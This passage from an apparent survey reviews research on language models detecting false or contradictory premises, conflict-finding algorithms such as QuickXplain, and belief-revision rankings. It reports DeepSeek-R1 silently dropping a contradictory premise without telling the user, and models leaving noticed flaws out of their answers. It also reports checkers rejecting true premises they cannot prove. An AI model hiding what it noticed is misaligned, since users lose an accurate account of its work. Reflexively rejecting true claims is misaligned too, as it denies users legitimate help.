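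The trade-off was milder on *CREPE*, where *PreWoMe* raised Gemini's average from 3.86 to 3.94 on false presuppositions and lowered it from 5.00 to 4.91 on ordinary questions. The fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B, earned the lowest score on every ordinary cancer question. All the cancer questions in its training data had false presuppositions, and the ordinary questions came from a general collection, so it may have learned to object whenever cancer came up.

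### Why the checkers reject true premises

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the models correctly extracted presuppositions and asked only whether each was true or false. The table shows the results without retrieved passages.

| Model | Syn-QA²: false ones caught | Syn-QA²: true ones accepted | Cancer-Myth: false ones caught | Cancer-Myth: true ones accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
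| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 74.0% | 93% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 26.0% | 96% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 22.7% | 97% | 22.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 96.3% | 15.0% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Gemma E4B | 98.0% | 9.0% | 98% | 23.3% |

The high rates for false presuppositions mean little on their own, because a checker that rejected everything would catch 100% of them. One that rejected nine out of ten claims at random would catch 90% of the false ones and accept 10% of the true ones. For any checker that ignores the truth, the percentage of false claims rejected and the percentage of true claims accepted add up to 100. On Syn-QA², Gemma's add up to 107, so its verdicts depended little on whether a claim was true, while Gemini's add up to 166. On the cancer questions, even Gemini's add up to 126.

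Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject presuppositions that they can't prove. The instruction may encourage this, since it asked for the single word "true" or "false" and didn't allow "I can't tell". Better evidence helped only partly. With four retrieved passages, Llama accepted 44% of the true Syn-QA² presuppositions instead of 23%, but Gemini accepted fewer than before (68%), and fewer still when it also reasoned (53%). With web search, Gemini accepted 76%. The passages came mostly from Wikipedia and pages supplied by the benchmarks, and the small models had no web search, so these models might do better with better sources.

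Semi-revision and screened revision reject a claim only when it contradicts something the system already holds. The system has no information about Ana Ruiz, so it would accept each of D, R, L and A. A checker that rejects every unproven claim would reject all four along with W, leaving nothing to put on the plaque. To avoid this, a checker needs at least three verdicts (refuted, confirmed and unknown), and it should keep unknown premises unless they conflict with something else.

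### What happens with five premises

A false alarm, the rejection of a true premise, becomes more likely with every premise that a request contains. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 74.0% of the true presuppositions in Syn-QA², so it raised a false alarm on 26% of them. If a request contains five true premises and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.78.

The chance of rejecting at least one true premise is 45% with two true premises and 59% with three. To keep that chance below 10% with five, the checker would have to accept about 98% of true premises.

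The errors are probably not independent. Someone who asks about an obscure museum is likely to mention several obscure facts, and a checker that wrongly rejects one may well reject the others. If the errors always came together, the chance of at least one false alarm would be only 26%. But the average number of false alarms is 5 × 0.26 = 1.3 per request whether or not the errors are independent. The 26% rate is for the kind of fact found in Syn-QA², and a model should do much better on a well-known fact such as when the Second World War ended.

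Suppose that 13% of premises are false and that the checker catches 92.3% of them, as Gemini did. Out of 1,000 premises, it would correctly reject 120 of the 130 false ones and wrongly reject 226 of the 870 true ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong.

This is too favorable to the checker, because the 13% is the share of questions that contain a false premise, not the share of premises that are false. If each question had five premises, each with the same independent chance of being false, that chance would be only 2.7%, and about nine in ten rejections would be wrong. The true figure depends on how many premises real questions contain and how false ones cluster, and we can't work out either from the 13%. Still, a system that rejects every premise its checker flags as false would mostly reject true ones.

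### Attempts to escape the trade-off

Tuning a prompt on both ordinary questions and questions with false presuppositions helped on Cancer-Myth but not reliably elsewhere. On *CREPE*, the tuned prompt raised Gemini's average score on false presuppositions from 3.86 to 4.30, but lowered its average on ordinary questions from 5.00 to about 4.60. If 13% of questions contain false presuppositions, the tuned prompt scores worse overall than plain answering. On Syn-QA², 8% of the plain answers to ordinary questions received the lowest score, 1, compared with 28% of those written with the tuned prompt.

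In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present DEDUCE, a method with an explicit safeguard against correcting too much. The model first splits the request into small claims, checks whether each is true and checks every pair for contradictions. It then plans its reply in three roles: a generator proposes corrections, a reviewer criticizes them for missed errors and for going too far, and an arbiter settles any disagreement. After this planning, the model corrects the user and answers the question. The team also trained models to do this without separate prompts.

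DEDUCE improved accuracy on MisFactQA, a set of 1,140 questions that its team built, each with one or more errors. The trained version raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30% to 71%. It raised GPT-4o-mini from 65% to 83% and DeepSeek-V3 from 70% to 85%, but with answers more than three times as long. The main results give no separate score for questions whose premises are all true, so we can't tell from them how many false alarms the reviewer prevents. The pairwise check would also miss part of the museum's problem. It can find that D contradicts A, but D, R and L are contradictory only when all three are taken together. A museum founded in 1950 can have a founder called Ruiz, and a woman called Ruiz can have founded a museum and died in 1941.

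A smaller test by Wang, Sun and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that models can be made more suspicious without losing accuracy on correct questions. They wrote a correct version and several faulty versions of each of 199 questions, and asked four models to answer them with and without a reminder that the question might contain errors. On correct questions, the reminder barely changed accuracy, which rose from 61% to 64% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 80% to 82% for Qwen2.5-14B, and stayed at 77% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Gemma3-12B. On questions with one false premise, the reminder raised accuracy from 12% to 43% for Llama and from 6% to 23% for Qwen2.5-14B, while the other two models stayed at 12% and about 1%.

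These results seem to conflict with the false alarms on Cancer-Myth and Syn-QA². The measure may explain some of the difference. An answer counted as accurate if it contained the right fact, so a model could wrongly question a true premise, then give the fact, and still pass. The reminder was also only a hint, whereas FP Identification requires the model to give a verdict before it answers. Testing whether a hint avoids false alarms would require using the same reminder and scoring the answers for needless doubt.

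All of this evidence comes from small or older models. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested Gemini 3 Flash and four open models of roughly eight billion parameters or fewer. Sathyanathan and colleagues ran their closed models, GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini 2.5 models, in December 2025 and January 2026. The strongest models tested in DEDUCE were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three studies included a Claude model, a full-size GPT-5 or anything from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generations. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on their multi-step questions, but all of those questions were unanswerable, so the results can't show whether the models would wrongly reject answerable ones.

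## Finding the premises that cannot all be true

A system has to test groups of more than two premises to find the contradiction among D, R and L (the founding in 1950, Ruiz as founder, her death in 1941). To repair the contradiction, it has to identify exactly which premises cause it. Computer scientists developed methods for this in several fields, including databases and fault diagnosis, and researchers have recently tried them on ordinary sentences, using a language model to run the tests.

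### Conflicts and hitting sets

After the system corrects W, the false date for the end of the war, the museum request still has two minimal conflicts: {D, R, L} and {D, A}, where A is the premise that the 40th anniversary is in 1975. The full list {D, R, L, A} is also contradictory, but it isn't minimal because it stays contradictory without L.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every minimal conflict, so removing all its members restores consistency. The museum's minimal hitting sets are {D}, {R, A} and {L, A}, which are the three options the plaque leaves. {D, R} is also a hitting set, but it isn't minimal, because removing D is enough. A minimal hitting set isn't always the smallest one. {R, A} is minimal because removing R or A alone isn't enough, even though {D} is smaller.

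Several fields discovered these ideas separately and named them differently:

| Field | Minimal conflict | What to remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief revision | Kernel | The sentences chosen by an incision function |
| Logic solvers | Minimal unsatisfiable subset | Minimal correction subset |
| Fault diagnosis | Conflict | Diagnosis |
| Databases | Minimal failing subquery | The conditions missing from a maximal succeeding subquery |

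In belief revision, a kernel for a sentence p is a minimal set of beliefs that implies p. The museum's conflicts are the kernels for a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an incision function selects at least one member of each kernel for removal. This definition allows the function to remove more beliefs than necessary, so it may choose {D, R}.

Whether a set of premises is a conflict also depends on the system's background assumptions. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) separates the premises being examined from background sentences that are assumed to be correct. For the museum, the background contains the arithmetic of anniversaries and the assumption that a founder has to be alive. If a designer leaves out that assumption because a bequest can create a museum, {D, R, L} is no longer a conflict.

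If the background includes the 1945 date, {W} is a minimal conflict, so every hitting set must contain W. A refuted premise is therefore a conflict with one member. It still makes sense to remove W first, because any group that includes W fails the test whatever its other premises are.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

A system that compared the museum's premises only in pairs might drop A because it contradicts D, find no other contradiction, and write a plaque naming a founder who had been dead for nine years.

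He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that, for lists of many sizes, every pair of claims can be consistent even when the whole list is not. Their construction can be described with people and rooms. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each work in one of two rooms, and a letter claims that Ana and Ben work in different rooms, Ben and Cleo work in different rooms, and Ana and Cleo work in different rooms. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because at least two of the three people must share a room.

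Checking groups of three isn't always enough. With four people and three rooms, the letter contains six such claims, and any five of them can be true together. With five people and four rooms, it contains ten, and any nine can be true together. No fixed group size is large enough for every list, so a system has to choose its tests based on what it has found so far.

### Failing database queries

Databases had a similar problem. When no record met all of a user's conditions, the database returned an empty list without indicating which condition was at fault. In the 1990s, Godfrey proposed reporting a minimal failing subquery, a group of conditions that no record meets in full, but that some record would meet if any one condition were dropped. Its counterpart is a maximal succeeding subquery, which keeps as many of the conditions as it can while still returning something.

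*Handling Failing RDF Queries* (Fokou, Jean and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a query to a university database for the ages of lecturers who teach a database course and do research on the Semantic Web. The database contains no ages and records research interests only for professors. The query therefore has two minimal failing subqueries, the age condition alone and the combination of "lecturer" with the research interest. Of its two maximal succeeding subqueries, one asks for lecturers who teach the database course, and the other for anyone who teaches it and does the research.

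Premises conflict when no possible history satisfies all of them, just as a database query fails when no record satisfies all its conditions. The same methods work for both because both tests are monotone, meaning that adding a premise or condition can't turn a failure into a success.

Godfrey's method for finding one minimal failing subquery goes through the conditions once. It takes each condition out and tests the rest. If the rest still fails, the condition stays out for good, and if the rest succeeds, the condition goes back in. On the museum's premises it works like this:

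1. Take out D. R, L and A are consistent, so D goes back.
2. Take out R. D, L and A are contradictory, so R stays out.
3. Take out L. D and A are contradictory, so L stays out.
4. Take out A. D alone is consistent, so A goes back.

The result is {D, A}. Step 1 also proves that D belongs to every minimal conflict, because removing D makes the whole list consistent. Fokou and colleagues show this for queries. Checking only whether giving up one premise could be enough takes one test per premise.

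### QuickXplain step by step

Godfrey's method needs one test per premise, which is fine for four premises but slow for a thousand. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain (2004) usually needs far fewer tests on long lists, because a single test can discard half the list. It splits the list in half and searches the second half with the first as background. Then it searches the first half, with only the premises it found in the second half as background.

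Here is the whole run on the museum's premises, in the order D, R, L, A. The general truths are in the background throughout.

| Premises tested | Result | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, R, L, A | Contradictory | The list contains a conflict |
| D, R | Consistent | The conflict needs something from L and A |
| D, R, L | Contradictory | A can be left out, and L is in the conflict |
| L | Consistent | The conflict needs something from D and R |
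| L, D | Consistent | R is in the conflict |
| L, R | Consistent | D is in the conflict |

QuickXplain returns {D, R, L}, the conflict that checking pairs misses. If the premises come in the order A, L, R, D, it returns {D, A} instead, because it gives priority to conflicts among the premises near the start of the list. Junker wanted the explanation to contain the constraints that matter most to the user, so the order expresses preferences. A designer who keeps the order in which the employee typed the premises is also expressing a preference, perhaps without realizing it.

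QuickXplain uses six tests in this run, one more than Godfrey's method if we count an initial test of the whole list for both, but it can need far fewer on longer lists. Its number of tests grows in proportion to k log n, where n is the number of premises in the list and k is the number in the conflict. If two claims out of a thousand contradict each other, QuickXplain needs a few dozen tests, Godfrey's method needs a thousand, and comparing every pair takes 499,500.

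He and colleagues also show that no method can do much better. Each test gives a yes or a no, so q tests can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities. A list of 30 claims has 435 pairs, so finding the one contradictory pair takes at least nine tests in the worst case, because eight can distinguish only 256.

Both methods assume that the test is monotone, meaning that adding a premise never removes a contradiction. Default assumptions, such as the one that the museum counts its anniversaries from its own founding, can break this rule. If the system learned that the 1975 party celebrated the older collection, D and A would no longer contradict each other, and QuickXplain could give a wrong answer. A designer can fix this by listing the assumption as a premise, so that it belongs to the conflict and the system can drop it instead of D or A.

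### Finding every conflict, and the smallest repair

One conflict isn't enough to choose a repair. A system that found only {D, R, L} would have no reason to drop D rather than R or L. It must also find {D, A} to detect that D is in both conflicts.

Fokou and colleagues describe a way to find the rest. Once the system has a conflict, it makes one smaller list for each member by leaving that member out, and tests each list. From {D, R, L} it gets three lists:

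- Without D, the list R, L, A is consistent, so giving up {D} is a repair.
- Without R, the list D, L, A is contradictory, and a new search finds {D, A}. Leaving out A as well gives the consistent list D, L, so {R, A} is a repair.
- Without L, the list D, R, A contains {D, A} too. Leaving out A gives the consistent list D, R, so {L, A} is a repair.

Leaving out D instead of A in the last two cases produces shorter versions of R, L, A, which the system can ignore. After a handful of tests, the system has both conflicts and all three minimal repairs. In 1987, Raymond Reiter published a related hitting-set algorithm for diagnosing faults without a proof of correctness. Rodler recounts that Russell Greiner later found and fixed a serious error in it. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) reports that QuickXplain has also been extended to find several conflicts in one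 pass.

This becomes much harder as the list grows. Godfrey's *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries* shows that, for a query with N conditions, a simple method finds one minimal failing subquery with N further queries. Finding any fixed number of them, such as five, takes time polynomial in N. But finding about N of them is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The same results hold for maximal succeeding subqueries. Godfrey's algorithm, ISHMAEL, finds the first few answers quickly and then slows down predictably.

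Finding the smallest repair is hard for the same kind of reason. A repair has to break every conflict, and a list can have exponentially many conflicts. Even when the system knows them all, it is NP-hard to choose the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict. Ten separate pairs of contradictory claims have 1,024 minimal hitting sets, one for each way of choosing a claim from every pair. Those are all the same size, but when conflicts overlap, minimal hitting sets can differ in size, and it can be hard to tell which is smallest.

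A common shortcut is the greedy method, which removes the premise that appears in the most conflicts and repeats until no conflicts are left. It works for the museum, where D is in both conflicts and each other premise is in one. But it can remove more premises than necessary. Suppose there are six conflicts, with X in three of them, Y in the other three, and Z in two of X's and two of Y's. The greedy method removes Z first because it is in four conflicts, then has to remove two more premises to resolve the other two. Removing only X and Y would have resolved all six. With m conflicts, the greedy method never removes more than 1 + ln m times as many premises as the smallest repair, which is about 2.8 times for six conflicts.

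None of this is a practical obstacle for a typical request. The museum's four premises have 16 subsets, so a program could test every one, and ten premises have 1,024. The hardness matters for long documents, or when each test takes a lot of computation.

### A language model as the judge

All these methods need a way to test whether a group of premises is consistent. A database can run a query, and a logic solver can test formulas, but a museum employee writes in English. QXR, a method from He and colleagues, therefore uses a language model to check whether a whole list of claims is consistent. If the check finds a contradiction, QXR runs QuickXplain, with the same model testing consistency, to find a minimal conflict. It then removes a small hitting set and repeats the process until the model finds no more contradictions.

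They compared QXR with giving a model the whole list and asking for its largest consistent subset. The lists came from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER. Each VitaminC list had 24 to 32 claims, including two to six that contradicted another claim in the list. The FEVER lists had 20 to 62, about 34 on average, and some claims were part of more than one conflict. The table shows recall, the share of valid claims that each method kept.

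| Model | VitaminC, all at once | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, all at once | FEVER, QXR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.805 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.877 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.947 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
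| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.780 | 0.990 |

The all-at-once method usually erred by over-pruning, which means removing more claims than consistency requires. On VitaminC, for example, 99.7% of the claims Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept were valid, but it kept only about 15 of the 24 valid claims in an average list. With QXR it kept about 23. For the museum, over-pruning would mean dropping D, R, L and A together, which would leave almost nothing on the plaque. He and colleagues also tried better prompts for the all-at-once method, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, but it still tended to over-prune.

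Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain on VitaminC, but part of it may come from failed answers in the all-at-once test. On average, only 65% of the claims it kept in that test were valid. Returning each list unchanged would have scored about 86%, so some of its answers were probably empty or unusable. On FEVER, the same model had higher recall and precision (the share of the kept claims that were valid) without QXR.

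The third test used RAMDocs, which pairs questions with conflicting search results, and lists of 30 claims with ten conflicts each. QXR raised recall for all five models, for example from 0.575 to 0.810 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision from 0.962 to 0.887, and that model's combined score fell slightly.

The experiments provide less evidence about conflicts like {D, R, L}. Every conflict in the VitaminC lists was a pair, so comparing all the pairs would also have found them, using a few hundred tests per list. QXR's advantage there is that it needs fewer tests and keeps valid claims. FEVER's conflicts were between a claim and the evidence that refutes it, which could involve several sentences, but the results don't distinguish larger conflicts from pairs.

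QXR could also remove more premises than necessary from the museum's request. In these experiments it found and broke one conflict at a time. It would start with {D, R, L}, where each premise is in one known conflict, so a fixed rule would break the tie. If the rule removed R, the next round would find {D, A} and might remove D. The plaque would then lose both the founder and the date, even though R is consistent with L and A. This weakness can't appear on the VitaminC lists because their conflicts don't overlap. A designer could avoid it by collecting all the conflicts before removing anything, or by trying at the end to put each removed premise back.

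The language model acting as judge can also make mistakes, such as labeling a group of claims contradictory and then labeling a larger group that contains it consistent, which would break the monotone rule. QXR collected each verdict only once, so a single mistake could misdirect the search.

Even a perfect judge would test only consistency, and He and colleagues warn that "consistency should not be equated with truth". When two claims contradicted each other, their scoring gave a method full marks for removing either one, even the true one. In the museum's case, D is the only premise whose removal alone makes the rest consistent, so a system that dropped D would get full marks even if the founding deed turned out to be dated 1950. He and colleagues also point out that sources may disagree for good reasons, and automatic removal could suppress a minority view that is right. They suggest weighting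 claims so that less reliable ones are removed first, which requires some way of ranking premises.

### Whether models notice a conflict unprompted

In QXR, the model is prompted to judge whether the claims are consistent. The museum employee asks only for a plaque, so a system also has to notice the contradiction without being told to look for one. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCBench, which measures this ability with mathematics problems. In one example, the task is to find how many of a library's 50 books are in Spanish. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but the problem also gives the German share as 20%.

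One response in the example uses 10% and answers 20 without comment. Another points out the contradiction, uses 20% because that figure came later, and answers 15. The second is much more useful because the user can see what went wrong, but its reason for choosing 20% is weak. The two German figures form a minimal conflict, so dropping either one resolves it, and the problem gives no reason to prefer the later one. Choosing the later figure follows the same rule as AGM revision, which always accepts the newest sentence.

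PCBench has 1,200 base problems, 100 for each combination of four types of error and three levels of difficulty. Each comes in a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check for errors. Li and colleagues tested 15 models and used o3-mini to judge whether each answer pointed out the flaw. Without the instruction, the models pointed out the flaw in 4.0% (o4-mini) to 40.5% (DeepSeek-V3) of the flawed problems. With it, the range was 53.5% (Llama-4-Maverick) to 77.9% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). o4-mini improved the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%, so it could find most of the flaws but hardly ever reported them unasked.

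Only two of the four types of error are contradictions among premises, and the other two are mistakes in a worked solution that comes with the problem. Models did best on direct contradictions, as in the library example, and DeepSeek-V3 caught more than 55% of these without prompting. Models did worse when the contradiction followed only from several premises together.

An example of the harder type has the same structure as {D, R, L}. Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn, a skein has 364 yards, and Mariah used 182 yards. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. Her grandmother used half a skein, and the question is how much they used together. The answer depends on which premise goes:

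- Without the quarter, the total is 364 yards.
- Without the 182 yards, it is 273.
- Without the 364 yards in a skein, it is 546.

DeepSeek-R1 detected the contradiction while reasoning and went back over it repeatedly, but then dropped the quarter and answered 364 without telling the user that anything was wrong. Li and colleagues think this may explain why some reasoning models score so low without the instruction. Flawed problems also made the answers longer. On the easy problems, o3-mini's answers were 3.9 times as long as its answers to the sound versions. The main results don't show how often the instruction made models object to sound problems, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the improvement.

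The same research group at Jilin University then tested code generation in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), creating 1,800 flawed programming tasks, known as FPBench, and running 15 models on them. The models reported the flaw in 12% to 57% of the tasks unprompted and in 46% to 81% when prompted to. GPT-4.1 went from 23% to 81%. However, two of the three types of flaw were deletions, such as a missing variable name or constant. Removing a hitting set can't repair these requests, because they have a missing premise and not a conflict, so the user has to supply what is missing.

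The newest benchmark from this group gives a better picture of recent models. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, wrote 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. Each came with information about the user and the available items. They tested 11 models, without any instruction to look for errors:

| Type of flaw | Requests | Average detection |
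| --- | --- | --- |
| The request leaves out something necessary | 1,300 | 10.0% |
| The request contradicts itself or the information supplied | 1,867 | 62.9% |
| The information needed isn't available | 1,020 | 76.8% |
| The request asks for something unsafe or impossible for the system | 436 | 67.2% |

The average detection rate was 51.5%, lowered by two older Llama models with rates of 19.1% and 22.7%. The other nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had rates between 53.8% and 60.0%. These rates are well above the unprompted rates in PCBench, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Two graduate students checked 500 answers and agreed with the automatic judges about detection 95% of the time.

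The 62.9% isn't quite the rate for requests like the museum's, because only 416 of the 1,867 contradictory requests contradicted themselves. The rest conflicted with the supplied information, such as the user's history or a business's opening hours, which makes them more like W than like D, R and L.

RPCBench also provides the false-alarm rate that PCBench's main results lack. Chen and colleagues gave the models 400 sound requests along with matching flawed versions. The models objected to 0.55% of the sound ones, about 24 of 4,400 answers, and to 49.45% of the flawed ones. Their false-alarm rate was much lower than that of the checkers in Wang and colleagues' tests, which rejected many true presuppositions. This is probably because RPCBench puts the evidence in the prompt, so a model can check the request against it and doesn't have to prove each premise from memory.

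Once the models detected a flaw, they were usually good at finding its source. Chen and colleagues scored how accurately each answer identified the cause, from 0 to 1, and the nine newer models averaged between 0.88 and 0.92. But in the seven models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the answers omitted 26.9% of the flaws the models had noticed while reasoning, and 22.7% for contradictory requests.

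## Ranking premises to decide which one goes

There are three minimal ways to repair the museum's two conflicts. A system can give up D (the founding in 1950), R and A (Ruiz as founder and the 40th anniversary in 1975), or L and A (her death in 1941 and the anniversary). To choose among them, it needs a reason to prefer one premise to another. AGM theorists use the entrenchment ordering for this, and they usually describe the agent as giving up the least entrenched beliefs first. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott describes the ranking in terms of choices, so that D is more entrenched than A if an agent who learned that they are not both true would keep D and drop A.

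### The five postulates

Gärdenfors required that an entrenchment ranking satisfy five postulates. In the table, p ≤ q means that p is no more entrenched than q, p ⊢ q means that q follows from p, ∧ means "and", and K is the belief set.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | If L ranks no higher than R, and R no higher than D, then L ranks no higher than D |
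| Dominance | If p ⊢ q, then p ≤ q | A claim never ranks above anything that follows from it |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q | "p and q" ranks at least as high as one of its parts |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K if and only if p ≤ q for every q | The claims that the agent doesn't believe, and only those, have the lowest rank |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths can have the highest rank |

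Dominance holds because beliefs are closed under logical consequence. Someone who gives up "the museum opened in the twentieth century" must also give up the belief that it opened in 1950, but they can give up 1950 and keep the century. Conjunctiveness holds because giving up "D and R" means giving up D or R, so at least one of the two must be as easy to give up as the combined claim.

Together, these postulates make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. By Dominance, p ∧ q ≤ p and p ∧ q ≤ q. By Conjunctiveness, p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. If p ≤ p ∧ q, then p and p ∧ q have the same rank, and since p ∧ q ≤ q, Transitivity gives p ≤ q, so neither part ranks lower than p. The other case is symmetric. Any two sentences can therefore be compared, because the first case gives p ≤ q and the second gives q ≤ p.

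Probabilities don't behave this way. If R and L are independent and have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, "R and L" has a probability of 0.855, which is lower than either. So an entrenchment ranking isn't a list of probabilities, even if a designer uses probabilities to rank the premises.

### What survives a contraction

With p ∨ q for "p or q" and p < q for "p is strictly less entrenched than q", the rule for contraction is

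q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < p ∨ q or p is a logical truth.

In words, the agent keeps q after giving up p if it already believed q and ranks "p or q" strictly above p. The exception covers the case where p is a logical truth, which nobody can give up, so the contraction changes nothing.

Suppose the employee had sent only D, R and T (the museum's 75th birthday in 2025), which are consistent, and then asked the system to forget the founding date. The system keeps R if "D or R" ranks above D, meaning it would sooner doubt the date alone than both the date and the founder. It gives up T if arithmetic counts as part of the logic, because D and T then imply each other, so "D or T" is equivalent to D and can't rank above it.

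Theorists have tried a simpler rule without the "or", which keeps q only if q itself ranks above p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one consequence highly implausible. Under this rule, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them removes the other as well. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she can't give up without losing the other.

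Adam Grove gave an equivalent model in 1988. It puts the possible worlds that fit the agent's beliefs at the center and the rest in spheres around them, with less plausible worlds further out. A belief's entrenchment is the distance from the center to the nearest world where it is false. To give up p, the agent adds the nearest worlds where p is false to the center, and another belief q survives if it is true in all the added worlds. Grove proved that revision by spheres corresponds exactly to AGM revision with a well-behaved preference, and so to revision by entrenchment.

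The ranking settles only the first revision. Huber's *Belief Revision I* (2014) gives the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday and thinks weather forecasts are never wrong. She is least attached to her belief about Wednesday and most attached to her belief about forecasts. When she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, she gives up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. She must now doubt either the forecasts or her memory of what this forecast was, and the theory doesn't determine which, because it gave her new beliefs without a new ranking.

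The same problem arises in a chat once the employee answers. Later theories address this by revising the ranking along with the beliefs. In some of them, the new information comes with its own rank, expressed by comparison with another sentence. An employee supplies such a rank by writing, "I'm as sure of the anniversary as I am of the founder's name."

### Why the ranks go on the listed premises

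All of this assumes that the agent starts with consistent beliefs. The museum request is contradictory, and all contradictory belief sets are identical, so we can't tell from its belief set how D ranks against A.

A designer could try to impose a ranking on it from outside, but the postulates allow only rankings that already determine which premises to give up. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weakest part. Given the general truths about founders, "D and R and L" is a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so Dominance gives it the lowest rank. At least one of D, R and L must therefore have that rank too, and so must at least one of D and A.

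The solution is to rank only the listed premises. The computer scientist Bernhard Nebel proposed such a ranking and called it epistemic relevance. Doyle (1991) points out in *Rational Belief Revision* that it has a practical advantage, since the designer can rank premises in any order without first working out which of them follow from which, a task that can be very slow or even impossible. General truths, such as the fact that dead people don't found museums, are left out of the ranking and protected as core beliefs.

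### Three ways to use the same ranks

Suppose a designer gives D a weight of 5, R a weight of 4, and L and A a weight of 3 each. The designer can use these weights to choose a repair in at least three ways.

*Least of each conflict.* The system drops the lowest-ranked member of each minimal conflict, which is L in {D, R, L} and A in {D, A}. The plaque then gives Ruiz and 1950, with no date of death. Alchourrón and Makinson developed a version of this method for belief sets, called safe contraction.

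In the top-down method, the system goes through the premises from highest to lowest rank and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. It keeps D and R, then rejects L and A. When no two premises tie, this gives the same result as Nebel's ranking.

*Smallest total.* The system adds up the weights in each minimal hitting set and gives up the premises in the set with the lowest total. {D} weighs 5, {L, A} weighs 6 and {R, A} weighs 7, so the system gives up D, and the plaque shows Ruiz and 1935.

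So the same four numbers lead to two different plaques. The table shows what happens when the weights change.

| D, R, L, A | Least of each conflict | Top down | Smallest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 4, 3, 3 | L and A | L and A | D |
| 7, 4, 3, 3 | L and A | L and A | L and A |
| 2, 4, 3, 3 | D | D | D |
| 5, 4, 3, 6 | D and L | D | D |

With D at 2, the rules agree, because D is the weakest premise in both conflicts and removing it is also the lightest repair. In the last row, the employee is very sure of the anniversary. Dropping the weakest premise in each conflict then removes both D, which ranks below A, and L, which is the weakest in the other conflict. But L contradicts nothing once D is gone, and the top-down method keeps it because that method checks each premise against what the list still contains.

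The rules differ in what they assume about comparing losses. Dropping the lowest-ranked premise in each conflict and working from the top rank down both use only the order of the ranks, so the answer is the same whether D is 5 or 7. The drawback is that no number of weaker premises can outweigh a stronger one. Doyle imagines a thousand premises that conflict with one ranked slightly above them all. A top-down method discards the thousand to keep the one, which Doyle finds unreasonable compared with a weighted comparison or a vote.

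Choosing the smallest total can handle the thousand premises, but it needs weights whose sums are meaningful. Giving D a 5 and L and A a 3 each commits the designer to saying that losing L and A together is worse than losing D. Few people could say whether D deserves a 5 or a 7, yet at 7 the lightest repair would be to give up L and A instead. The result also depends on whether the list includes T. If T is listed with a weight of 2, the repair that gives up 1950 totals 7, so giving up L and A is again the lightest repair.

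### When two premises tie

Without L, the only conflict in the request would be between D and A, and they might have the same rank. Entrenchment-based contraction would then give up both, so the plaque would have no founding year. Doyle objects that this is rarely rational. If keeping D and keeping A are equally good and both are better than keeping neither, an agent that wants the best outcome should pick one.

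Pollock and Gillies take the opposite view of ties in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. Suppose someone in a windowless room hears from Jones that it is raining and from Smith, whom they trust equally, that it isn't. On Pollock and Gillies's view, the person in the room should believe neither report until they learn more.

Doyle's argument depends on whether guessing is better than leaving a blank. It probably isn't for a bronze plaque, since a wrong year would stay there for decades and a missing one is easy to add. In an informal reply, the system could use one year and mention the other.

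A system may also be unable to compare two premises, which is different from judging them equal. Lindström and Rabinowicz generalized AGM to allow several equally reasonable revisions, and their ranking can leave some beliefs incomparable. For the museum, the theory could then produce a short list of repairs, and someone who knows the museum would choose one.

### Letting probability assign the blame

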